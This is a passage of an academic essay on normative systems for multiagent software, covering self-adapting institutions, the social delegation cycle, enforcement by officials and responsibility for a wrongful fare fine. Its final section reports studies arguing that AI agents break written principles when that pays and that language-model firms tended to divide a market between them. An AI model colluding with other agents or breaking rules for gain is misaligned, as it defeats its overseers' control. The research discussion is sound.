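The fine in Haifa stayed at 10 shekels while lateness doubled. In *Towards Self-configuration in Autonomic Electronic Institutions*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar propose institutions that respond to such failures by adapting their regulations to meet their goals. An electronic institution is a software environment that fixes what other programs may do and under what circumstances. Different people write those programs, often to pursue their own interests, so rules that work for one population of programs may fail with another.

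Arcos, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rosell list three components that such an institution has in addition to those of an ordinary electronic institution. They are an explicit set of goals G, an information model I and a normative transition function δ, which changes the rules of interaction. If a railway worked like this, one cycle might run as follows:

1. G contains the goal that no more than one passenger in twenty rides free.
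2. The railway counts its passengers and finds that two in twenty ride free. It records this in I, together with the current fine and number of inspections.
3. Since the railway has missed its goal, δ replaces the current rule with another, perhaps one that doubles the inspections.
4. The railway counts again.

Simulations of traffic control have shown that an institution of this kind can adapt to different mixtures of agents. Bou and colleagues also tried a different method in *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, where the institution adapts by finding a similar earlier problem and reusing or adjusting its solution. Their *Norm Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions with Multiple Goals* deals with institutions that have several goals at once. For example, a railway that wanted both fewer free riders and fewer complaints would need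 some way of deciding how many complaints to accept for a given fall in free riding.

This work is a good answer to the objection that a normative system can't have goals because it consists of rules. The norms and the mechanisms for changing them adjust behaviour towards a stated result without an official having to approve each change.

The programmer chose the institution's goals, so someone who believes that only people act can reply that the institution merely carries them out. But the programmer may have no idea which rules the institution will end up with. A more serious limitation is that the simulations show what someone can build, not what existing legal systems are like. Few legal systems have an agreed list of goals that could serve as G.

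### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a definition that helps to distinguish these cases. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the way it chooses its actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. They developed the definition to improve safety analyses of machine learning systems, and they derive from it a procedure for discovering agents from data. They do not apply it to fare rules.

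Suppose a statute sets the fine for riding without a ticket at 60 euros, but passengers begin to treat the fine as a price and more of them stop buying tickets. The fine is still 60 euros, so the fixed schedule fails the test. A system that included the legislators when they were drafting the statute might pass, because they might have chosen another amount if they had expected this result. But if nobody has looked at the statute since, the schedule and the inspectors who apply it don't adapt.

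Rules that revise the fine automatically can fail too. Suppose the fine is 60 euros, 8 per cent of passengers ride free, and the rules add 10 euros to the fine after every year in which more than 5 per cent do. If each increase reduces free riding by one percentage point, the fine reaches 90 euros and stays there. If each increase instead raises free riding by one point, then after five increases the fine is 110 euros, 13 per cent of passengers ride free, and the railway is about to raise the fine again. The fines differ only because the counts of free riders differ, since the railway follows the same rule in both cases, even when this increases free riding.

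The railway described earlier passes the test because its board must try something else if a change doesn't help. The board keeps higher fines if they work, but if they backfire, it lowers them and perhaps puts more inspectors on the trains. Its response to free riding therefore depends on the effect its fines have. An electronic institution would pass for the same reason if δ chose new norms according to how earlier ones had performed. It would fail if the programmer had fixed in advance which norm replaces which, whatever the results.

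Whether a policy changes depends partly on how generally one describes it. "Keep what works and change what doesn't" could also be called a fixed rule, one the board follows in both cases. Still, a passenger can predict the first railway from only the formula and the yearly count, but she needs to know what the second is trying to achieve to predict that it will abandon higher fines. The test doesn't show whether the agent is the railway or the people on its board, since they adapt as well.

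An observer can rarely see how an institution would behave if its actions had different effects, so the best evidence often comes from measures that backfire. Even then, it matters why the institution changed course. The Haifa centres cancelled a fine after lateness had doubled, but they did so as part of the experiment, not to correct a mistake. They would presumably have cancelled it in the same week even if every parent had started arriving on time.

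## How individuals delegate a goal to a normative system

Some norms begin with the people who will have to follow them, unlike the fine for lateness in Haifa, which parents weren't asked about. Passengers who want their trains to keep running might agree that everyone must pay a fare and that anyone who doesn't must pay a fine. Boella and van der Torre call this social delegation, in which individuals hand a goal to a normative system and the goal becomes the content of its obligations.

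### Relying on a friend and relying on a rule

Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, treats delegation between two people as giving part of one's own plan to someone else. In its weakest form, the other person needn't know. A student reading on the train may notice that the woman opposite uses the same stop, and get off whenever she packs up her laptop. In stronger forms, the student asks the woman to warn her, and the woman agrees. Institutional delegation goes further, because the person delegating also passes on powers, resources and some duty that used to be his own or his organisation's, as when a railway manager appoints an inspector.

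In the stronger forms of delegation, the other person has to take the goal on. Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption, which means coming to have a goal because one believes that someone else has it. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013), he distinguishes three reasons for adopting a goal. A friend may buy the student's ticket out of kindness, an inspector may collect fares for his wage, and two people may push a stalled car together because both need it to start. The reason affects how reliable the person is. The inspector could gain by skipping the inspections and still drawing his wage, but someone who stops pushing the car defeats his own purpose.

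A list of fare rules can't adopt a goal in this way, because it has no beliefs about what anybody wants. When passengers delegate a goal to a normative system, people still have to adopt the goal, and Castelfranchi explains how norms lead people to do this. A norm is a request to a whole class of people. Someone who thinks she belongs to that class works out what the norm requires of her and comes to expect the same of everyone else in the class. So the student who pays because passengers must pay is annoyed, not just surprised, when the man beside her doesn't. She may glare at him or tell the inspector, which helps enforce the norm in carriages without an inspector.

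### Three steps from desires to norms

Boella and van der Torre first described the process as a "social delegation cycle" in 2004. Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, then turned it into a model of bargaining with three steps:

1. **Goal negotiation.** The agents, or people representing them, merge their individual desires into a social goal.
2. **Norm negotiation.** They turn the goal into obligations for each agent, with sanctions or rewards attached.
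3. **Acceptance.** Each agent accepts the norm if it expects the others to comply and if compliance serves the desires that the cycle started with.

They call the process a cycle because the third step returns to the desires of the first. They compare it to how a single person decides what to do, first settling on a goal and then making a plan. The main difference is that a person can usually count on herself to carry out her plan, while a group has to give each member a reason to do his part.

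A programmer can also design norms in advance, but this works badly in systems that anyone may join. A single legislator can issue them, but then one corrupt or deceived legislator can spoil the whole system. Conventions can emerge without planning, but they take a long time and are hard to change. Negotiation avoids these problems, but somebody has to devise a bargaining procedure that is both fair and reasonably quick.

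### A law for two passengers

Boella and van der Torre introduce the cycle with definitions from Tennenholtz's work on artificial social systems. A game for two agents is a tuple ⟨N, S, T, U₁, U₂⟩, where N is the pair of agents, S and T are their respective sets of strategies, and U₁ and U₂ give their payoffs for every combination of strategies. A *social law* restricts the agents to subsets of these strategies, S′ ⊆ S and T′ ⊆ T.

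Tennenholtz assumes that agents are cautious and judge a strategy by its worst result. Let U₁(s, T′) be the lowest payoff that agent 1 can get from strategy s while agent 2 keeps to T′, and define U₂(S′, t) in the same way for agent 2. The social goal is a number e, a payoff that the law should guarantee to both. Two definitions then do most of the work:

- A law is **useful** for e if each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees at least e when the other obeys. That is, U₁(s, T′) ≥ e for some s in S′, and U₂(S′, t) ≥ e for some t in T′.
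- A useful law is **quasi-stable** if neither agent can do better by breaking it while the other obeys. No strategy outside S′ gives agent 1 a higher guaranteed payoff against T′ than the best strategy in S′ does, and the same holds for agent 2.

Suppose the student and a nurse are the only regular passengers on a small branch line. If both pay, the line runs well. If neither pays, it barely runs. If only one pays, the other enjoys a tolerable service for nothing. Their payoffs, with the student's first, form a prisoner's dilemma:

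| | Nurse pays | Nurse rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Student pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Student rides free | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a law, the student and the nurse both ride free, because each gains by not paying, whatever the other does. Each ends up with a payoff of 1, which is also the most that either can guarantee alone.

In goal negotiation, the nurse and the student look for something better than 1 and settle on e = 3. They couldn't have chosen 4, because no law guarantees 4 to both of them. A law that made the nurse pay and let the student ride free would give the student 5 but the nurse nothing.

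In norm negotiation, a student and a nurse consider the law "pay", which leaves each of them only one strategy. If both obey the law, each gets 3, so it is useful. But it isn't quasi-stable, because the student gets 5 instead of 3 if he doesn't pay and the nurse does.

They therefore need a sanction. If free riding brings a fine worth f, the student gets 5 − f by breaking the law while the nurse obeys it. She would get 3 by paying, so free riding is no better for her when 5 − f ≤ 3, which requires a fine of at least 2. This assumes that every free ride is fined.

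Quasi-stability only covers cases in which the other agent obeys the law, but a fine of 2 also deters free riding when the other agent breaks it. If the nurse rides free, the student gets 0 by paying and 1 − 2 = −1 by riding free, so she still does better by paying. With a smaller fine, such as half a point, she would ride free too.

Some laws need no sanction. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to pass each other safely, and do not care whether both keep left or both keep right. "Keep right" is useful and quasi-stable without a sanction, because a driver who breaks it while the other obeys will crash. Boella and van der Torre count such a norm as a convention. The reason to obey it depends more on what other people do than it does with the fare law, since a driver who expects everyone else to keep left would be foolish to keep right.

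A stable law also does little good if its goal is poor. In the passengers' game, the law "ride free" is quasi-stable with no fine, because anyone who pays while the other rides free gets 0 instead of 1. It is even useful if the passengers' goal is a payoff of no more than 1. The first step of the cycle is meant to prevent this by requiring a goal that improves on what the agents would get with no norm.

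The simple version leaves out most of what happens in a negotiation. A single number e applies to both passengers, so neither can bargain for a better deal than the other. Nothing in the game explains how they arrive at 3, or why they choose one law when several would work. Desires are represented as payoffs, goals as a number, and norms as a restriction on strategies, which makes it hard to trace one back to another.

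### Merging what people want

The fuller version of the cycle represents all three as rules, in the style of Boella and van der Torre's other models. A set of effect rules E specifies what leads to what, and the social goals belong to the group as a whole.

A proposed social goal has to come from *merging* the agents' desires. Logicians developed merging operators to combine conflicting sources of information, partly by borrowing ideas from the theory of voting. Boella and van der Torre adapt them to desires and require, among other things, that the result meet these conditions:

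- It is consistent, provided that the effect rules are.
- It follows from everyone's desires taken together, so it can't include something that nobody's desires support.
- If all the desires are compatible with each other and with the effect rules, the result includes them all.
- It depends on what people want and not on how they word it.
- If two groups' separate results are compatible, the result for the combined group includes both.

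They also adopt a fairness condition for operators that merge the desires of two agents. If the result is compatible with one agent's desires, it must be compatible with the other's too. Suppose the student wants the heating on and the nurse wants it off. Fairness rules out both "heating on" and "heating off" as goals, because each is compatible with only one agent's desires. The social goal could leave out the heating instead.

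Even when fairness holds between two agents, one member of a larger group can still lose. Boella and van der Torre give an example with four agents, adapted here to a station. The first person wants a café, and the second wants a waiting room. The third wants music if there is a café, and the fourth wants no music if there is a waiting room. No two of these desires conflict directly, but satisfying all four would require the station both to have music and not to have it.

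Merging can produce more than one acceptable goal. The group can keep the first three desires and drop the fourth, or keep the last three and give up the café. Both results meet the conditions, although each disappoints a different person. The conditions rule out every unfair or inconsistent goal but give no reason to prefer the music lover to the person who wants quiet, so the group still has that choice to negotiate.

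### What a norm must achieve

Once the group has a goal, someone proposes a norm to achieve it. A proposal combines a set of obligations with a set of sanctions or rewards. If agent a is obliged to do x under norm n, failing to do x leads to a violation, written ¬x → V(n, a). Another rule, V(n, a) → s, links the violation to a sanction s. Both are effect rules, like the rule that a dropped glass breaks.

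Apart from being new, a proposed norm has to meet three conditions:

1. **Full compliance achieves the goal.** If nobody violates this norm or any existing one, the social goal follows.
2. **Full compliance is possible.** The agents can meet the new obligations together with all the old ones.
3. **The sanctions are unwelcome.** Each agent wants to avoid its own sanction, and any rewards are things that the agents want.

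The first condition would exclude a rule that passengers must greet the driver, if the goal is to pay for the trains. The second would exclude a duty to buy tickets from a machine on the platform, if an older rule closed the platform until the train arrived. The third would exclude a free coffee as a "fine", at least for passengers who like coffee.

The conditions are fairly weak. A sanction must be unwelcome, but it need not be large enough to change anybody's behaviour. A fine of 1 on the branch line would therefore pass, and only the acceptance step would reveal that it doesn't work. The conditions also don't limit how unequally the norm may divide the work. Fairness is a condition on the social goal, and a perfectly fair goal can become an obligation for one person to do nearly everything.

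### Three negotiators and five tasks

Boella and van der Torre illustrate the bargaining with three groups of agents and five tasks. Members of the first group can do tasks 1, 2 and 3, members of the second can do 2, 3 and 4, and members of the third can do 3, 4 and 5. Completing tasks 1, 3 and 5 gives a good result, and completing all five gives the best one. Each agent wants the tasks it can't do itself to be done and has a weaker desire not to work.

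The groups agree on the best result as their social goal. This goal must reflect some wish for the result as a whole, not only wishes about single tasks, because the best result depends on task 3. All three groups can do task 3, so none of them lists it as a task for others.

Each group sends one negotiator. They take turns to propose a division of the tasks together with sanctions, and the other two then accept or reject it in order. A proposal succeeds only if everybody accepts, and nobody may make the same proposal twice. A negotiator whose turn it is to propose may instead end the talks. The example runs as follows:

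| | First negotiator | Second negotiator | Third negotiator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First negotiator's proposal | task 1 | task 2 | tasks 3, 4 and 5 | the second accepts, the third rejects |
| Second negotiator's proposal | task 1 | tasks 2 and 3 | tasks 4 and 5 | the third and the first accept |

Both divisions achieve the goal and give each negotiator only tasks that it can do, so the conditions on norms give no reason to prefer either. The third negotiator avoids doing three of the five tasks only because it can refuse. The negotiator that makes the second proposal takes over task 3, and the first negotiator still has a single task.

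Boella and van der Torre also consider what would happen if the third negotiator made the next proposal, keeping only task 5 and leaving tasks 2, 3 and 4 to the second. The proposal would fail, and the first negotiator would end the talks. To decide what to do, the third negotiator has to imagine both continuations and compare their outcomes. Since it minds losing the best result more than it minds working, it is better off with two tasks and an agreement than with no tasks and no agreement.

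Working backwards from possible endings like this is the same recursive modelling that the student used against the railway, applied here to other negotiators. The method requires a limit on how long the talks can last, because otherwise there is no last step to start from. The negotiators must also know each other's desires, and know that the others know them. Real negotiators often hide what they want, and Boella and van der Torre grant that representing beliefs about beliefs about desires efficiently is still an open problem.

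After the negotiators agree, the members still have to do the tasks. In the example, each group has several members, and a task needs only most of the members who can do it. A member who expects the others to work can stay at home and enjoy the same result. As with the branch line, the solution is a norm under which each member's failure to do its task counts as a violation and carries a sanction that the member minds more than the work.

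### When an agent accepts a norm

Negotiators can agree to things that the people they represent dislike, so the cycle ends with a separate test. In the formal definition, an agent accepts a norm if two things are true:

1. The norm fulfils some desire that would otherwise have gone unfulfilled.
2. Every other agent's best decision is to comply, provided that the rest comply too.

The second condition is close to quasi-stability. It concerns only the *other* agents, so the student could accept the fare law while planning to ride free herself. But for everyone to accept the norm, the nurse must accept it too, and she will only do so if the student's best decision is to pay. So if everyone accepts the norm, the condition covers everyone's behaviour.

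The first condition is weaker than the idea behind it, because the definition leaves out the costs of complying. Boella and van der Torre describe accepting a norm as weighing costs and benefits, where the social goal has to be worth the trouble of complying. Suppose the passengers want a lamp on the platform, and a norm obliges them all to spend every Saturday installing and guarding one, or lose their homes. They would all comply and get the lamp they wanted. By the definition they accept the norm, though hardly anyone would call this a way of delegating their goals.

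One could repair the definition by requiring each agent to prefer the whole outcome with the norm to the whole outcome without it. The fare law on the branch line passes this stricter test because each passenger gets 3 instead of 1. The test also fits their remark that a norm is really effective only if people respect it because they accept it, not just because they fear the sanction. A large enough sanction can make people obey almost any norm, so obedience alone is poor evidence that they delegated the norm's goal.

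This matters for real fare rules, which few passengers helped negotiate. They were already in force when the student first boarded a train. She could use the cycle more to test the norm than to explain its history, by asking whether the norm serves something she wants and whether others have enough reason to comply. If both are true, she can treat the railway as pursuing one of her goals even though she never instructed it.

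### Norms that serve their issuer

The people who issue a norm may have aims of their own. Rosaria Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum dealt with this in a 1998 account of how an autonomous agent adopts a norm. Boella and van der Torre draw on this account, which separates recognising something as a norm from accepting it.

To recognise a norm, an agent first checks whether it rests on a norm she already recognises or comes from someone entitled to issue norms. She also considers why that person issued it. If she believes he did so only to satisfy a private desire, she won't treat it as a norm. For example, if a station manager orders passengers to wait in the café, a passenger who knows that he owns the café and has no other reason for the order will treat it as a personal demand.

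A norm meets this requirement as long as the student doesn't believe it benefits only its issuer, even if she doesn't know what it is for. A fare that pays for both the trains and the manager's bonus therefore passes, and so does a purely selfish rule whose purpose nobody has guessed. Boella and van der Torre respond by building the general interest into the first step of the cycle, where a goal has to come from merging everyone's desires. This works for norms that people negotiate themselves, but for a norm made by others, the student has to rely on her beliefs about its issuer.

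According to Conte and colleagues, an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if she sees doing so as a way to achieve some further goal of her own. She may want to avoid a fine or earn praise, or she may benefit more directly from everyone's compliance. The student, for example, may accept the fare rule without wishing to pay for its own sake, believing that the branch line will survive if passengers in general pay. Conte and colleagues treat the case as much stronger if the agent believes that the required act itself serves her goal. Someone may follow the quiet carriage's rule, for instance, because he can't read while he is talking. He has made the content of the norm his own goal and would keep quiet in any carriage.

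Castelfranchi's later paper conflicts with the idea that people accept norms to get what they want. He argues that a norm applies to people whether or not they consent. They can disobey it, but they can't cancel the duty. He compares citizens to a child whose mother makes him brush his teeth. She wants to prevent decay, but he brushes to obey her and make her happy, and he may not know what decay is. Governments similarly ask people to do things for the public good without relying on them to understand how those things help. Castelfranchi calls such people "subjects" rather than cooperators.

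Delegation therefore means something different for Castelfranchi than it does in the social delegation cycle. In the cycle, people hand over a goal but still judge whether the norm serves it, whereas for Castelfranchi they hand over much of that judgement too. Some of this is unavoidable because nobody has time to work out the reasons for every rule, and he thinks it should rest on trust in institutions rather than fear of them. But he also calls it alienation, because people who have stopped evaluating norms cannot easily notice when a norm serves the interests of one class or of the legislators.

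The two accounts probably suit different norms. Passengers can work out that their fares keep a branch line open, and they would notice if the line closed anyway. Few passengers could judge a rule about the minimum distance between trains. They may want to arrive safely as much as an engineer does, but they can delegate that goal only by trusting someone else to choose the means.

### Bargaining power

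In the cycle, Boella and van der Torre treat everyone's position as symmetrical when the group chooses its goal. Unequal power matters in the second step, when the group decides who does what. In the example of the five tasks, only the first group can do task 1 and only the third can do task 5. The second group has no task that only it can do, so the other two could complete all five without it. The rule that everybody must accept a proposal protects the second group's negotiator, since under majority voting the others could assign it a heavy share of the work.

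A related 2004 model by Boella and van der Torre makes power more explicit. A group already has an obligation, and its members negotiate how to divide it. Three kinds of sanction may follow. One falls on the whole group if the job isn't done, whoever is to blame. Another falls on an individual who doesn't do the share he agreed to. The third falls on anyone who breaks off the negotiations, and it can vary from person to person. For example, older boys might be punished harder for this than younger ones.

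Suppose some boys must do three jobs to clear a hut, or they will lose a day trip. One job is lifting a table, which only the oldest boy can do. The others make him a final offer. Losing the trip would be as bad for him as doing one and a half jobs, so he will agree to lift the table but not to do a second job as well. The others care more about the trip, so they have to do the other two jobs. Now add a penalty for refusing the offer that is as bad for him as two more jobs. Refusing would then be as bad for him as doing three and a half jobs, so he would accept even an offer that gave him all three.

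His strength gives him power over the others only because he can tolerate the group failing. It can also be a disadvantage, since every workable agreement leaves him with the table, while anybody could take over the sweeping. Boella and van der Torre therefore say that being the only one who can do part of a job is sometimes a drawback and sometimes an advantage.

They contrast this with contracts, where people also choose whom to deal with. Someone with a rare skill can then use one possible partner's offer to get better terms from another. Members of a group who are negotiating a norm for everyone can't choose their partners, which may make the result less unequal. But it also means they can't look for other partners if the bargain goes against them.

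Unequal power makes it harder to infer a group's goals from the norm it adopted. The boys all wanted to keep the trip, and that goal is compatible with the oldest doing one job or three. The division of jobs reflects how much each boy had to lose. Someone who read the obligations as a record of the group's goals, as Boella and van der Torre's agent model encourages, might conclude that the group wanted the oldest boy to do most of the work.

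### Whether the cycle needs the system to be an agent

Boella and van der Torre's social delegation cycle explains where norms come from without treating the normative system as an agent. In the cycle, agents play games with each other, and Boella and van der Torre write that attributing mental attitudes to the system "is not a necessary assumption". The agents have desires, the group has social goals, and the system consists of norms and their associated violations. In their other work, a person plays a game against the normative system, whose goals are that person's obligations.

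The model makes enforcement automatic. A student who doesn't pay commits a violation, and the sanction follows from it, as in Anderson's logic. Nobody overlooks her or lets her off, so the system never has to decide whether to enforce the norm. This simplification is reasonable in a model of how people choose norms, but it leaves out the cost of enforcing them. On the branch line, a fine of 2 makes the law stable only if somebody imposes the fine, and the two passengers might have to pay an inspector more than the law is worth to them.

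*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) also models a normative system without giving it goals. It starts from a Kripke structure, which is a set of states joined by arrows for the possible moves between them. A normative system is the set of arrows that are forbidden. For the student, boarding without a ticket would be one of these arrows. Each agent has goals in order of priority and decides whether to comply based on what the others will do. A normative system of this kind would meet none of the conditions in Wooldridge's notion of an agent, which was used earlier as a test for normative systems.

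Even if the social goal belongs to the group and not to any one member, nothing in a single round of the cycle pursues it after the agents have accepted the norm. If the passengers pay their fares and the line closes anyway, the model still contains the goal of keeping it open, but the norm stays the same. The goal is a record of what the negotiators agreed to aim at, not a mechanism for adjusting anyone's behaviour when the norm doesn't work.

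Boella and van der Torre do allow the steps to be repeated, which could change this. Suppose the passengers meet every January and renegotiate the fare or the fine if the line is still losing money. The arrangement would then adjust its means to reach a result, like the railway whose board had to keep revising its fines. Here too, though, one could reply that only the passengers are agents.

A passenger who missed the meetings may still find it easiest to assume that the railway has the goal of keeping the line open. This assumption will mislead her wherever the norm results more from someone's bargaining power than from the goal that everyone at the meetings shared.

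## Control and responsibility once a goal has been delegated

Train passengers who have agreed on a fare and a fine for not paying it still need someone to check tickets. A normative system can pursue the goal they delegate to it only if people, such as inspectors, judges and clerks, do most of the work. The passengers then depend on officials they may never meet, and they need some way to control them and correct their mistakes.

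### Officials and the system empower each other

Castelfranchi calls the relation between a normative system and its officials mutual empowerment. As Boella and van der Torre (2008) explain it, the system empowers the people who play its roles, and they in turn empower the system. For example, a railway gives its inspectors the authority to fine passengers 60 euros, and without inspectors it has no way to find out whom to fine.

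Delegating a goal to officials gives them some control over the system. If all the inspectors keep riding the trains but stop writing fines, the fare rule is still valid, but passengers can ignore it. The railway can take away the inspectors' powers, but doing so won't get any passengers fined.

Legal systems use procedural norms to keep officials doing their jobs. Boella and van der Torre's *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems* describes these as instrumental norms that motivate people in roles to act, for example by recognising violations or applying sanctions. The roles follow the separation of powers, Montesquieu's doctrine that different people should make laws, judge cases and carry out the judgments.

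Suppose a railway splits the inspector's job between a judge j and an officer p. In the earlier notation, the railway's two goals about enforcement then become two duties, with s₁ and s₂ as the sanctions for neglecting them:

- Oⱼₙ(violation, s₁ | ¬buy): the judge must treat riding without a ticket as a violation.
- Oₚₙ(fine, s₂ | violation): the officer must fine the student once the judge has found a violation.

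The officer's duty depends on the judge's finding, not on what the student did. If the judge wrongly clears her, the officer has nothing to enforce, and he oversteps his role if he fines her anyway. Dividing the roles makes it harder for one person to punish an enemy, but it also adds a step where enforcement can fail. If the judge and the officer each do their part 90% of the time, independently of each other, only 81% of free riders are fined.

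### Powers and duties

Giving someone a power is different from giving him a duty. For example, a platform attendant may have a duty to report free riders but no power to fine them. An inspector on his way home may have the power to issue fines but not have to use it.

Under Boella and van der Torre's 2006 definition, a normative system delegates power to an official when his act counts as creating an institutional fact, such as a violation, and the system has the goal that this fact be recognised. If the system passes on only the goal, the official lacks the means to achieve it. If it only makes his acts count as its own, it may or may not want him to act. By their definition of obligation, he has a duty to act only if failing to act would also count as a violation, for which somebody could punish him.

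The difference affects whom we can blame. If free riding spreads because nobody reads the attendants' reports, the attendants have still done their duty. An inspector who, on his way home, fines only passengers he dislikes has misused his power, although nobody could have complained if he had fined no one.

### Making the enforcers enforce

The judge and the officer also need a reason to do their duty, which brings back the problem of an endless series of enforcers. Formal models can easily hide this problem. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos describe a student who wants to keep a library book longer than the library allows. The library can't fine him, but it can introduce an obligation that brings in a finance agent, which can. Without this obligation, the game has two equilibria, one in which the student returns the book on time and one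 in which he doesn't. The obligation leaves only the first, because the student wants to avoid a fine above all else and expects one if he is late.

The finance agent is reliable because of how Oren and colleagues define obligations. Every obligation has a creditor, who wants it fulfilled, and a rational creditor prefers outcomes with fewer violations. The finance agent is the creditor for the fine, so by definition it wants the student to pay, whereas a real finance clerk might have other priorities.

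Grossi and colleagues end the series with an automatic sanction. This works for a surcharge that a computer adds to an account, but not for the ticket on the dead phone, because somebody has to judge the excuse. Inspectors can also watch each other, as Boella and van der Torre suggested, but two inspectors who always work together may trade favours. The railway can make this harder by changing the pairs every week.

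Another option is to rely on people who already have a reason to act. A passenger who is wrongly fined will appeal without anyone ordering her to, but one who rides free won't report the inspector who missed him. Complaints therefore expose excessive enforcement much better than they expose neglect. For neglect, the chain usually has to end with someone who does the job out of habit or because he thinks he should.

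### Everyone obeys and the line still closes

A norm can fail to achieve its social goal even if it is perfectly enforced. Boella and van der Torre require that full compliance with a proposed norm achieve the goal, but they check this against the group's own rules about what leads to what, which may be wrong.

Suppose a branch line costs 1,000 euros a day to run. It has 400 passengers a day, of whom 300 pay the 3-euro fare, so it earns 900 euros. The passengers want to keep the line open and believe it would earn 1,200 euros if everyone paid. They introduce a fine, and volunteers check every train. Within a month nobody rides free, because the 100 passengers who didn't pay have switched to bicycles. The line still earns 900 euros a day, and it closes.

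The mistake was the belief that free riders would become paying passengers. Nobody broke the norm, and the officials did nothing wrong. The passengers could never have found the mistake in the records of violations, which showed the fine working perfectly. To find it, they would have had to compare the line's income with its costs. They could then perhaps have tried a higher fare or a cheaper timetable.

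### Inspectors with interests of their own

Since the 1970s, economists have studied unreliable representatives as the principal-agent problem. A principal engages an agent, which here just means a person who acts for her. The agent's interests differ from hers, and she can't fully observe the agent's effort.

Suppose a ticket inspector would give up 20 euros of pay to sit in an empty carriage instead of working, and a supervisor checks on him one shift in ten. If he cares only about money, the penalty must be at least 200 euros to deter him, because he has only a one in ten chance of being caught. The railway could instead pay him 5 euros for every fine. He would then check the whole train, but he would also have a reason to reject a passenger's excuse about a dead phone. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the part of a job that is easy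 to measure can draw effort away from the rest of it.

The railway's managers also learn most of what they know about free riding from the inspectors' own reports, so they rely on the people they have to supervise for evidence. They can get a second source by paying an auditor to count free riders on a few randomly chosen trains.

### Rules made for private ends

People with the power to make norms may use it for their own benefit, like the station manager who orders passengers to wait in a café he owns. Oren and colleagues ask which obligations an agent with such power should introduce to achieve its own goals. This is fairly harmless in the library example, since other readers presumably want the book, but by the same reasoning the station manager should give his order to achieve his own goals.

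Boella and van der Torre's agent model makes this kind of misuse hard to see. If sanctions are the only clue to what the railway wants, and inspectors fine passengers who wait anywhere but the café, then the railway wants people to use the café. To discover that the goal is private, one has to ask who proposed the rule and who profits from it. The railway could ban managers from making rules that benefit them, though it would then depend on them to disclose what they own.

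### Following the rule instead of its purpose

Officials can also fail by being too loyal to the rules. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "displacement of goals" for the way following a rule, which starts as a means, can become an end in itself. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on Byrd's American expedition, had interrupted the five years of continuous residence in the United States that the rules required.

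Merton traced this to organisations' need for officials to behave predictably. Organisations therefore train people to keep strictly to the rules and promote them for doing so. The same discipline makes it hard for officials to adapt to cases the rule's makers didn't foresee. An inspector who fines a passenger he knows has paid may gain nothing by it, and may even be the most conscientious inspector on the line.

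Ticket inspectors are difficult to control well. Stricter rules and closer supervision discourage them from neglecting the job, but also from letting off a passenger who has obviously paid. More discretion allows them to make sensible exceptions, but also to let off their friends. How much discretion they should have depends on which mistake is more common and does more harm.

### One wrongful fine

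Suppose the student buys a monthly pass on the last day of January. Because of a software fault, the inspectors' scanners show passes bought on the last day of a month as expired, and under the rules a pass that scans as expired counts as no ticket. The inspector sees her receipt and believes her, but he fines her because the rules don't let him accept receipts. Two other passengers have already complained about the fault to a manager, who hasn't read their letters.

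If the railway is a group agent, the fine was its own wrong, even if nobody who worked there was seriously at fault. The inspector knew that the passenger had paid, and the letters explaining why her pass had failed were in the manager's office. Nobody had connected these facts, but the railway could have had a procedure for doing so. Passengers would also have reason to watch the railway as they would anyone to whom they had delegated a goal, perhaps through an ombudsman who publishes the number of mistaken fines.

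Holding a normative system responsible requires something like List and Pettit's view that groups can be real agents, because it makes little sense to blame something that is an agent only metaphorically. Briggs's distinction applies even to a real group agent, since the railway may be fit to bear responsibility although penalising it would do little good.

If only people act, the inspector's act counts as the railway's through proxy agency, but any blame belongs to particular people. The manager probably deserves most of it, because she had the information and the power to act on it. Whoever banned receipts deserves some too. The inspector could have refused to issue the fine, but he had little choice if he would have lost his job for refusing. On Ludwig's account, even the citizens who accept the legal system have a small part in the fine, though it would be strange to blame them for a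 faulty scanner.

This view identifies who has to act. Its difficulty is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If the manager had 400 unread letters because the board had halved her staff, we would look for someone to blame on the board, but its members had never heard of the scanners.

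If the normative system is only a set of rules, the natural response is to redesign it. The railway could require inspectors to check an expired pass against the sales records, or let a receipt suspend the fine until a clerk has checked it. It could then test the new rule on all of January's fines. This most directly protects the next passenger, but it doesn't return the student's 60 euros. A set of rules can't owe her money, and people have to redesign it, so this view also needs an account of which people are responsible.

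The two views disagree less in practice than in theory. Suppose the student proves the mistake ten years later, when everyone involved has left. If the railway is a group agent, it still owes her the money. If only people act, the present staff did nothing wrong, but their posts include a duty to pay the railway's debts, so she still gets her refund. The views differ more over an apology. A group agent could apologise for what it did itself, whereas on Ludwig's view the present director would be speaking on behalf of people who made the mistake before she arrived.

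### Rule systems for artificial agents

Recent experiments with artificial agents mostly treat rules as a tool that can be redesigned. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that designers can't rely on AI agents to keep to written principles when the agents would gain by breaking them. They propose changing the agents' payoffs through sanctions. If uᵢ(a) is agent i's payoff from a combination of actions a, an institution changes it to uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a), where Sᵢ(a) is the sanction. If the sanction for departing from the desired outcome is larger than what any agent could gain by it, no agent has a reason to depart alone.

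In a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by having language models run two firms that made the same two products. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate with each other. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues had found that such firms tend to divide the market, each taking over one product.

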